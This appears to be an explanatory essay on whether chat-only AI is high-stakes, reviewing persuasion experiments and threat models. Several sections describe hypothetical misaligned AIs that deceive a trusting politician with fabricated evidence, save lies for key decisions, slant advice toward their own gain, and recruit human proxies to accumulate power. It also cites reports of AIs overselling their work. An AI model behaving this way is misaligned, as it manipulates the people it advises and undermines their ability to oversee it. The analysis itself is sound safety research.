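# Influence through conversation: whether chat-only AI belongs among high-stakes deployments

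## What chat-only AI is and why its stakes are disputed

A chat-only AI is a system that can talk to people and do nothing else. Suppose a health ministry official can fund either a larger vaccine stockpile or a network of laboratories that watch for new outbreaks, and asks a chatbot which to choose. The chatbot recommends the laboratories, but it cannot sign the order or move the money. If the official then funds them, the chatbot's answer has helped direct national spending, even though a person took every action needed to carry out the decision. Discussions of catastrophic risk from AI usually concern systems that operate computers and accounts themselves. People disagree about whether chat-only systems deserve the same kind of concern.

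### What counts as chat-only

In a chat-only deployment, the AI system affects the world only through the text or speech a person receives. In direct action, by contrast, the system uses tools, credentials or accounts to change something without a person carrying out the step. The distinction depends on whether a person performs the step, even if they give it little thought. An engineer who pastes a chatbot's code into a live system without reading it has still used a chat-only system. If another program runs the same code automatically, the deployment is no longer chat-only.

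Few large products strictly meet this definition. Many chatbots now search the web, keep notes from earlier conversations or operate other software. Search mostly changes what a system can tell people. Memory lets one conversation shape the next, which affects whether a system could pursue anything over weeks. Software that books or buys on a user's behalf acts directly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of the company's September developer conference, announces plugins for ChatGPT, as well as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that people use the company's Gemini app "to do things" as well as to ask questions. Chat-only AI is therefore partly an idealisation, but a useful one, because any danger from talk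 alone will remain after a developer adds tools.

Chatbots have a very large audience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports for ChatGPT in February. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and some people use both products. Far fewer people use agents. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenAI event, gives just over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's agent products, which is about 3% of the 1.2 billion.

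### The argument for counting conversation

Whether so large an audience amounts to a danger depends on a short argument about where an AI's goals matter. The argument that follows uses four terms. A system's leverage is how much its outputs can change resources or decisions in the world. A high-stakes context is a deployment in which the system's behaviour could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A system is misaligned if it pursues ends, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Its goal coherence is the degree to which its behaviour in different situations serves the same end. For example, a chatbot would have high goal coherence on health spending if it favoured one vaccine maker whenever a question touched on the subject, and little if its preference changed with the wording of the question.

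1. To contribute to a catastrophe by pursuing a misaligned goal, an AI system needs to pursue that goal consistently only where it has leverage. Elsewhere its behaviour can be as erratic as you like.
2. The usual examples of systems with leverage are agents, which hold tools, credentials or money.
3. People act on advice. A system that only gives advice therefore has leverage too, through the people who follow it.
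4. So goal coherence in conversation might matter for catastrophic risk, as well as goal coherence in agents.

Step 1 resembles an argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*, which uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI has a genuine option of going rogue, meaning that it could successfully seek power in ways nobody intended. He argues that a developer needs an AI to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. Step 1 applies the same reasoning to the threat, since a dangerous system does not have to be consistent everywhere either. Carlsmith also offers an extreme version of step 3, in which a superintelligence skilled enough at manipulation might be dangerous to interact with in all but the most restricted exchanges. This conjecture illustrates how an AI could have dangerous options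 without having tools, though it concerns superintelligence and is little evidence about the official's chatbot.

Step 2 describes how people usually discuss the subject, and it excludes chat only if someone treats the list of examples as complete. Step 3 matters more to the argument. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people consult chatbots about money, jobs, medical problems and legal matters, and some let the chatbot decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes users who asked "what should I do" or "tell me what to say", took the reply as authoritative and came back for further instructions. Most often the AI had supplied a complete script, which the user appeared to follow unchanged; outright commands were less common. The researchers had classed these conversations as potentially distorting what people do, so they show that such reliance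 exists but not how common it is. Many of the scripts also concerned the users' own relationships and careers, where mistakes can be painful but the leverage is small.

Three views object to different steps of the argument. Those who think conversation alone is enough to make the stakes high say that step 2 gives too few examples and that the "might" in step 4 is too weak. Those who think human choice keeps conversation weak reject step 3, because advice affects the world only through a person, who can check, ignore or forget it. The third view is that the stakes depend on who is listening, so step 3 holds for some listeners but doesn't justify step 4 for chat as a whole. On this view, the health official's conversation could be a high-stakes context even though a student's question about the same vaccines is not.

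### Harm, goals and sufficiency

Disputes about these steps often conflate three questions: whether chat can do great harm, whether that harm requires a goal, and whether chat alone could cause a catastrophe. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Chat-only AI could do great harm by influencing a single person with enough power. Bad advice about outbreak surveillance might lead to many deaths even if only one official read it. Chat-only AI could also do harm because so many people use it. If one in a million of OpenAI's weekly users asked about a decision that could hurt thousands of people, there would be 1,200 such conversations a week. The proportion is invented, but with this many users even very rare uses occur often. Regulators already treat influence over people as a serious hazard of its own. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the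 European Union's code of practice for AI models lists four risks that providers must always assess: harmful manipulation; loss of control; cyber offence; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

An AI can influence people in these ways without having a goal. Correlated advice errs or leans the same way in many conversations because it comes from the same model. Suppose a model overstates the value of stockpiles because its training data did, and twenty ministries follow its advice. They all buy vaccines, and none builds the laboratories that would have caught the next outbreak. Accidental influence can also occur in a single case. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that it was sentient, and said so publicly after his supervisor had dismissed the idea and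 put him on leave. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, treats this as inadvertent persuasion because Google did not intend to convince him. To include such cases, the paper defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, with or without intent.

A goal would add direction and persistence, but it requires much more of a model than merely overrating stockpiles does. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need before it sought power as in loss-of-control scenarios. Its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must understand the world well enough to recognise routes to power, care about outcomes over a long enough time horizon, and judge going rogue to be better, all things considered, than its best alternative. He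 thinks that existing agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, but he is much less sure about those on incentives. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may be unable to hack its way to extra computing power and use it in time, however helpful that would be. A chatbot in a short conversation is in a similar position, unless it can somehow carry out a plan across many conversations.

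Sufficiency is an even stricter test, because a conversation leads to catastrophe only if the official follows the advice, colleagues raise no objection, the money goes to the wrong place and the outbreak arrives. But a high-stakes context, as defined above, needs only a substantial contribution. One can therefore deny that conversation could ever cause a catastrophe by itself and still count some conversations as high-stakes. *Artificial Influence* makes the weaker claim, warning that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to humanity's loss of control over its own future.

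Burtell and Woodside's historical examples show that writing can have a large effect without its author controlling what that effect is. *Silent Spring* warned against the pesticide DDT and contributed to its eventual ban. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards instead. A misaligned AI that could act only through words would run the same risk of an unintended effect with every person it tried to steer.

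### Persuasion, manipulation and the size of a shift

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can examine. A chatbot persuades the official if it tells her how much sooner laboratories detect outbreaks and gives figures she can check. It manipulates her if it makes up the figures or plays on her fear of losing her job. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word persuasion for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. This distinction is sharper but hard to apply to experiments, because researchers cannot tell from a measured change of opinion alone which kind of influence produced it.

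The hard cases are those in which nobody can tell whether the system intended anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four dimensions for sorting these cases: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, a system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward or lowers its loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Developers who trained a chatbot on users' approval could therefore give it an incentive to flatter users, whether or not it has intentions.

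Experimenters measure the result as an attitude shift, the difference in stated opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and a comparison group. The design used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, is a good model of the method. Adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, then talked for about nine minutes on average with a language model under instructions to argue for a set position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The calculation is a subtraction:

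attitude shift = average rating after the persuasive conversation − average rating in the control group

Suppose two groups of officials rate the statement "laboratories should come before stockpiles", and both average 44. One group then has a conversation with a chatbot that argues for laboratories, and its average rises to 56. The other group has no such conversation but averages 46 when asked again, perhaps because being asked made people think. The attitude shift is 56 minus 46, or 10 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 12 and wrongly attribute the extra two points to the chatbot. Some researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. If that is 25 points here, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations.

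A 10-point shift is realistic. In one of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues measured shifts of between 8.6 and 11.8 points for four models, all from 2024 or early 2025. Simon compares a change of about this size to that of a person who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. These figures are averages, so everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in five may have moved 50 and the rest not at all. A choice between two policies also has a threshold. Moving an official from 45 to 55 could change the decision, while a colleague who moves from 20 to 30 still buys the vaccines. The leverage of a given shift therefore depends on how many people were close to the threshold and on what they control.

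People's stated opinions can also differ from their actions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or receiving no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions.

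Advice may matter more in other kinds of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* covers 30 kinds of choice with 1,500 participants, and records which way people leaned before any chat and what they finally decided. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was measurably sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. On average, it moved people away from their initial leanings and left choices less polarised than in the group that had no chat. The effect passed a lenient statistical test in 10 of the 30 tasks, where chance alone would produce about three significant results in either direction. So conversation did change decisions, though a reader of the transcripts would probably have expected it to push people further the way they already leaned.

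## The view that conversation alone is enough

The attitude shifts in these experiments come from a few minutes' conversation with an unfamiliar system. People who think conversation alone makes the stakes high mostly have in mind an adviser that someone has consulted for months and found reliable, and whose next answer bears on a decision about money, weapons or laws.

The idea that an AI could be dangerous through conversation alone is older than today's chatbots. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, since its answers could steer the people who asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the same worry informally in his AI-box games, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing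 it. The sceptical essay *Levels of superpersuasion* objects that the players knew they were emailing Yudkowsky and not guarding a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AIs much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. Even if such systems could not pull levers, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

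Later, more detailed arguments rely less on an AI that can outwit anyone. One is about trust an AI has earned, another about deals that benefit both sides, and a third about slow changes in what people value.

### One bad answer among many good ones

Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines a busy politician whose AI is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. She trusts the AI because it has been right before. It once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, but she dismissed them, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her, falsely, that the adviser is secretly undermining her. It says this in the same helpful tone as much of its surprising advice that proved true, and other evidence seems to support the claim. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences,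 a think tank report criticizes his record, and constituents have emailed about the issue he told her to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available.

A user's good experience with an AI doesn't protect her from being deceived by it. Suppose an honest AI is always right, and a strategic liar is also right except when it lies, which it does in one answer out of a thousand. She starts with a 10% suspicion that her AI is the liar, then receives 200 good answers. An honest AI would certainly have produced that record, and the liar would have produced it with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. By Bayes' rule, her suspicion should fall only to about 8%. If the liar is saving its one lie for a particular decision, her suspicion shouldn't fall at all, because both kinds of AI would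 have given the same 200 answers. Trusting a track record means assuming that the next piece of advice will be like the earlier ones, but a strategic liar can choose when to lie.

Parts of the story go beyond chat-only deployment, since an AI needs accounts and tools to send synthetic emails or decide what reaches an inbox. The accusation and the feeble counterarguments require only conversation. Some of the corroboration might too, if the chief of staff and the think tank had consulted the same model.

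Rushing lists eight influences on what people believe, including a source's past usefulness, the views of colleagues, repetition and self-interest, and argues that a powerful AI could use most of them. He thinks the hardest to exploit is the habit of checking claims. But checking takes time, and he expects people who distrust highly competent AIs to lose out to people who don't. If an AI lied to a politician, someone harmed by the lie might come forward with the truth, but the politician would probably hear it as one argument against many. A rival AI might also expose the lie, but Rushing isn't confident that it would have either the motive or the opportunity.

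He assumes that AIs outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. To explore a bad case, he also supposes that they are trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods, that they collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. Today's systems are not that capable, but they are useful enough for people to rely on them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes a flaw that fits the argument: AIs oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. If advice follows the same pattern, users will learn to trust it on easy questions, where they can check the answers, and then rely on it for questions too hard for them to check.

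That version of the problem doesn't require the AI to have a goal. A deliberate lie does, though it takes less planning than it seems to. The politician is the one who trusts, so the AI doesn't have to remember her or behave well to prepare for a later betrayal. A model that lied about only one subject would benefit from the trust its honest answers had earned. The goal can also come from someone else. Rushing's examples include a foreign state that tampers with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty.

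### Deals that are good for both sides

Rushing's politician acts on a falsehood, but Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI could persuade people with true evidence alone. The easiest way to persuade someone to do something, he argues, is to convince them that it is in their interests, and that is easiest when it is true. An AI could therefore persuade people without falsehoods if it were very good at finding actions that benefited both the listener and itself.

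He draws a comparison with a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a share at any time and profits from the gap between its two prices. Suppose Anna needs cash today and would sell a share for anything above £97, while Ben, who arrives tomorrow, would pay up to £104. The market maker buys from Anna at £99 and sells to Ben at £101. Anna is £2 better off, Ben £3 and the market maker £2. Together they gain £7, the whole difference between Anna's valuation and Ben's, without anyone having to lie.

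Favours can work in the same way. Suppose the health ministry has laboratory time that the agriculture ministry wants, agriculture has cold storage that the army wants, and the army has transport that health wants. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one side has something the other wants. In a three-way exchange, if each gives up something it values at 2 and receives something it values at 10, each gains 8. An adviser who knew all three could propose this exchange and ask each ministry in return for a concession it values at 3, such as access to more of its data. Each ministry would still be 5 better off, and the adviser would have learned things that will help it find the next exchange.

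The number of possible exchanges grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs and 240 possible three-way loops, while a thousand people form about 500,000 pairs and 332 million loops. Most would be worthless, and no human broker could search them all, but Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to search far more of them than any human could.

His historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had almost no formal authority and both previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He persuaded senators to exchange assignments so that they got committees they valued more, which gained him influence. Many senators dealt with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

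Chatbots can already do the part of this that involves one person. When a user describes a problem, they often suggest something useful, and they can argue for it well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive in text than expert humans. Brokering is harder because it requires knowing what many people want, and ordinary chatbots keep different users' conversations separate. A broker also needs a way to store what it gains, as a market maker does in a bank account and Johnson could by remembering who owed him a favour. A chat-only system with no money and no memory across users would have to benefit within the conversation, for example by recommending whichever helpful option also helped the AI.

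True reasons can mislead in that situation. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the health official and nothing to the AI, and another is worth 8 to her and 5 to the AI. The AI can accurately argue that the second plan is much better for her than doing nothing, as long as it doesn't mention the first. The official gains 8 from following this advice, which is 2 less than she would have gained from an adviser that put her interests first.

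This mechanism requires a goal, because an adviser with no goal to serve has no reason to slant its advice. But the goal could belong to a person or a company. Binder allows for an AI that serves whoever deployed it, such as an assistant that favors its firm's other products.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could leave what it gains in the hands of human proxies. The AI would back several ambitious people, drop those who fail and keep helping those who make progress. The essay cites dictators such as Lenin as evidence that people can win a state this way, and argues that an AI, like Lenin, could wait years for a crisis. Backing many proxies does raise the odds of success. If each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred of them would give a 63% chance that at least one did. But if each also had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of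 them exposed it would be under 1%. These figures are invented, but working through people does risk exposure, which the essay largely passes over. One reader also objected in a comment on the essay that cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words.

### Whether good deals can add up to harm

Binder calls rational persuasion a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be. This is right, because an AI that can deceive can also choose not to, so it must be at least as persuasive as one that can use only true reasons. But this doesn't establish how high the bound is, which depends on how many mutually beneficial deals exist and whether listeners can tell true evidence from false. Someone who can't check an AI's figures needs another reason to believe them, most likely the AI's record of good advice, so Binder's mechanism relies partly on Rushing's.

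It might also seem that an AI limited to beneficial deals would be harmless, since hardly anyone benefits from a catastrophe. Binder replies that a person can gain from their own deal and lose more from everybody else's. Suppose 100 officials can each accept a deal worth 10 to them. Each acceptance makes the AI slightly more powerful, which costs every official 0.5, including the one who accepted. An official who accepts is 9.5 better off than if they had refused, whatever the others do. But if all of them accept, each gains 10 and loses 50. With N people, a private benefit b, and a cost c to each person from every deal, the trap exists when

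c < b < N × c

If b is greater than c, each person does better by accepting, but if b is less than N × c, everyone does worse when all accept. This trap doesn't always arise. If each deal cost every official only 0.05, each would be 5 better off if all accepted.

Economists have studied this structure outside AI. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) models one party that makes separate deals with many others, each of whom is affected by what the rest agree to. He finds that when offers are public and deals harm those who stay out, the parties make more deals than would be best for them as a group. In one of his examples, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival needs many customers to cover its costs, so each customer who signs makes the rival less likely to enter the market and leaves the remaining customers with less to gain by holding out.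 The same could happen with advice if each ministry that relied on one AI made it harder to keep an independent team of experts going.

Voting can make the trap worse, because one vote rarely decides the result. *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy* (Dahm, Dur and Glazer, 2012) models a firm that suggests it is more likely to invest in districts whose representatives support its policy. When no single vote is decisive, every legislator who wants the investment votes in favour, and they all end up worse off than if they had all voted against.

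*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outside party can manipulate a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose a proposal would cost each of five committee members 10. The outsider promises 11 to any member whose yes vote is decisive, and a penny for any other yes vote. Every member then does better by voting yes, whatever their colleagues do. All five vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider owes only five pennies.

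Harm can also arise without any outsider. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* cites examples from Riker and Brams (1973) in which two committee members benefit from swapping votes but the committee as a whole ends up worse off. Such trades harm third parties unless everyone affected can take part in the bargaining. Likewise, if no deal could go ahead until all 100 officials had agreed, each would be choosing between a loss of 40 and no change, and would refuse.

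Chat-only AI also lacks some of the tools in these models. It has no money or factories to promise, so it would have to offer people advice instead. Its conversations are also private, which can rule out at least one tactic, divide and conquer. In this scheme, a dealmaker wins some people over with generous terms so that the rest accept poor ones for fear of being the only ones left out. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that this can work when offers are public, but not when offers are private and people who receive an unexpected offer don't change their beliefs about what others were offered. Privacy isn't complete protection, though, since Segal finds that private deals can also add up to harm.

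Binder suggests that competition might help, because rival AIs would accept smaller cuts, as rival market makers do, and people might have a guardian AI to compare offers for them. But he isn't sure the competition would stay even, because an AI that found slightly better deals could use the proceeds to find still better ones.

Even when no AI is seeking power, advice that is sensible for each recipient can also cause harm when many follow it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. If a model warned twenty health ministries of a vaccine shortage, each would have good reason to order early, and the rush of orders could cause the shortage.

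### Slow changes in values

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, before ChatGPT, is about effects that could take years. It observes that people generally want to preserve their ideologies and impose them on others, and that ideologies that stress this tend to grow. At present, children don't hold exactly their parents' beliefs, and how well an idea fits the facts has some influence on whether it spreads. Persuasive AI tutors, assistants and companions could reduce both effects. If 80% of each generation keeps its parents' creed, about a third of the descendants still hold it after five generations. If AI tutors raised the figure to 98%, about 90% would.

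The ideologies that spread most aggressively would then gain the most, and their truth would matter less. People who feared that someone else's AI would manipulate their children would have a reason to let them see only content from their own side. In the essay's most extreme scenarios, the result is stable authoritarianism, or groups so isolated that they can barely cooperate. Either would make the world worse at handling dangerous technology.

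The essay compares an AI's influence to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse, because the AI would have unlimited time with each person. It doesn't assume that an AI could transform anyone in a single conversation. It argues that evolution should have left people with few easy weaknesses for an untrusted stranger to exploit, and notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. In one scenario, users find an assistant so reliable on everyday matters, where they know the truth, that they also trust it where they don't, and read the news through its summaries. In what the author calls "very made-up" numbers, there was a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The chance was also 30% for a companion that formed an emotional bond with its user, and 15% for an AI that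 could win people's trust after they had been told that it might be lying.

Today's chatbots already resemble the assistant in some respects, though it is unclear how many users trust them that far. Companion chatbots had a large audience even before ChatGPT. *Artificial Influence* reports that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot designed for long conversations, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people text each other, but the length of a conversation doesn't show whether it changed the user's values.

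None of this requires an AI with a goal. Developers could train a system to persuade using only short conversations, after which people could report their opinions. By the essay's arithmetic, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Training on customers' approval could also unintentionally teach assistants to give people good arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of the other side's. A government could also steer what chatbots say. In 2017, two chatbots in China went offline for modification because they had criticized the Communist Party.

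The less polarised choices in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* are some evidence against the idea that chatbots entrench people's views, but the experiment measured individual decisions, not the effect of years of use. *Risks from AI persuasion* is also wary of alarm, and says most past worries about declining public reasoning seem to have been wrong. Its author suspects the bigger danger is a world in which developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, but persuasive AI still damages people's ability to reflect on their values. The essay puts the overall threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

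## The view that human choice keeps conversation weak

All of these mechanisms begin with a person who is listening to an AI and inclined to believe it. Sceptics think an AI will often struggle to get that far, and that even if it does, the listener's other advisers and the AI's rivals will further weaken its influence before anyone acts on what it says.

### Getting someone to listen

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AIs can out-argue expert humans but points out that they can't make anyone listen. Volunteers in persuasion experiments have agreed to a long conversation, which suggests to him that they don't hold their opinions very strongly. A political canvasser, by contrast, first has to keep people from closing the door. When one campaign tried using chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied.

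Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part for the same reason. He cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, against $100 with traditional methods. The saving isn't larger because campaigns still have to pay to reach people, even though the conversation itself costs very little. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies how people decide whom to believe, made a similar point in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting people on Facebook to read it costs more. An AI that wrote a thousand more articles would reduce only the cost of writing.

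This is a good argument about unsolicited messages, and Tadepalli says he has political and social media persuasion in mind. But a health official who asks a chatbot about vaccine stockpiles has chosen to listen, which makes her more like the volunteers in the experiments than a voter approached by a canvasser. Mercier's explanation of why people ignore so much also supports the other side. He thinks scepticism is sensible when information arrives from everywhere and people "can't really exchange arguments" with whoever is trying to convince them. With friends and colleagues, he says, they mostly change their minds when they should. People can exchange arguments with a chatbot too, as they can with friends and colleagues.

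Users' attention still limits what an AI can bring up. If a chatbot has a goal concerning vaccine policy, a user who wants help with a spreadsheet won't listen to it on that subject, and suddenly raising vaccines would look odd. The chatbot would have to wait for the right person to ask. Correlated advice doesn't face this obstacle, because people with a decision to make raise the subject themselves.

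### Suspicion of the source

Once people are listening, they may still doubt what they hear. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them partly because everyone watches where others are going. They are more concerned about speakers' interests than about speakers' mistakes, since a speaker may gain by misleading a listener. Mercier adds that if listening had harmed people on average, they would have evolved to stop, so human dependence on communication suggests that people are fairly good at judging it.

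Even moderate suspicion should remove much of an adviser's influence. Suppose the official thinks stockpiles and laboratories are equally likely to be the better choice. An impartial adviser recommends stockpiles 80% of the time when they are better and 20% of the time when they aren't, so that recommendation should raise her confidence in stockpiles from 50% to 80%. An adviser paid by a vaccine maker recommends them 95% of the time either way, so his recommendation should not change her confidence at all. If she can't tell which kind of adviser she has and thinks the two equally likely, her confidence should rise only to about 60%. She can also close the chat window, which makes it easier to end a conversation with an AI than with a colleague.

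Experiments suggest that people respond to a source's purpose in roughly this way, but not to the mere fact that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the label and also the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them little. Knowing this did not prevent the chatbot from persuading them, and half of the effect remained even when people saw a full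 description of what it was trying to do.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an American experiment in which participants who were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party were 28% less persuaded than those who received no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more. The chatbot had instructions to stay truthful and was presenting the consensus view among economists, so the warning made people more resistant to better information.

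In both experiments, somebody told the participants what to be suspicious of. Nobody can give such a warning about a misaligned AI whose goal is unknown, and people are poor at spotting a hidden interest on their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose products with the help of a chatbot that was promoting some of them. They detected the bias with 35.1% accuracy when they were explicitly warned and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout. When the researchers told the model to conceal its persuasive intent, accuracy fell to 9.5%.

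People may even resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, cites evidence that people resist chatbots less because they see them as less biased and less intent on persuading. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work in which it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

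Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that vigilant people look for reasons to doubt what they are told, and that an AI may supply none of the usual ones. One of Mercier's examples fits this argument. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, and the dogs can take this as proof of fitness because a sick or old gazelle couldn't do it. Among people, a fluent and well-organised explanation is similar evidence, because it is hard to produce without knowing the subject. Language models produce fluency whether or not they are right, and they have no visible stake in the answer. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others, which would be a problem for ministries.

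His account is a hypothesis, and it leaves room for people to adapt. He notes that people learn much of their vigilance, as when they came to discount advertising during the twentieth century. *Language models are persuasive* also argues that people will trust models less if the models become unreliable. That should work for mistakes people notice, but it might take years for an outbreak to show the official that the advice she got was bad.

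### Advisers with their own agendas

A reader commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* compares AIs to human technical advisers, who are often misaligned too. Some exaggerate the threats their field studies, and some have political leanings. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, which does harm but hasn't destroyed democracies. The reader expects AI advice to cause problems of about the same size, and doubts that developers would let their AIs speak freely on the biggest questions.

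The comparison is persuasive because it doesn't require officials to be especially wise. An epidemiologist wants the laboratories, a vaccine company wants the stockpile, and the treasury would rather pay for neither. The official allows for these interests and compares what the three say. A biased chatbot would be a fourth adviser to treat the same way.

Rushing replies that human advisers have found it difficult to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the politicians they advised still did most of the thinking about what was true and who stood to gain. He expects an AI to be both an adviser and an assistant that summarises documents and conversations. Even a chat-only system can do this if the official pastes in the memos. If its summary weakens the epidemiologist's case, the official can weigh her advisers fairly and still get the wrong answer. Her suspicion of experts might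 also make things worse. According to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), people who distrust the humans available to them can transfer their trust to an AI. She would then rely on the AI to judge between her other advisers, instead of treating it as one of four.

The reader also asked Rushing what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers would not have convinced them of anyway. He had no particular belief to suggest. He thought a catastrophe was more likely to build up from many decisions that were each tolerable, though he didn't rule out a few very important ones. The example of the 100 officials and their deals shows that this could happen, but the argument for treating chat as high-stakes would be stronger if someone could name the decisions.

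### Rivals, colleagues and the press

The official's advisers might contradict a bad answer, but so might a colleague, a newspaper that investigates, or another company's chatbot if she asks it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, raises the possibility that AI-written arguments for the two sides of a question cancel each other out.

Some experimental evidence supports this optimism. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, so truth had no consistent advantage. But when people whose belief had grown stronger then received a correction, the effect reversed.

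In an experiment, the researchers know who needs correcting. A journalist can check a public claim about vaccines but doesn't see an official's private conversation, and the official's colleagues see only the decision and the reasons she gives for it. Sometimes the truth comes out only after people have acted on a false claim. Another comment under Rushing's essay mentions a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because of an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up. The error later became public, and the police chief resigned in January 2026.

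A second chatbot can help only if the official consults it and knows what to do when the two disagree. Rushing thinks the official might trust one far more than the other, lose faith in both, or attribute the disagreement to the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make. He hopes for better procedures, such as structured debates between AIs, but doesn't think they would be foolproof.

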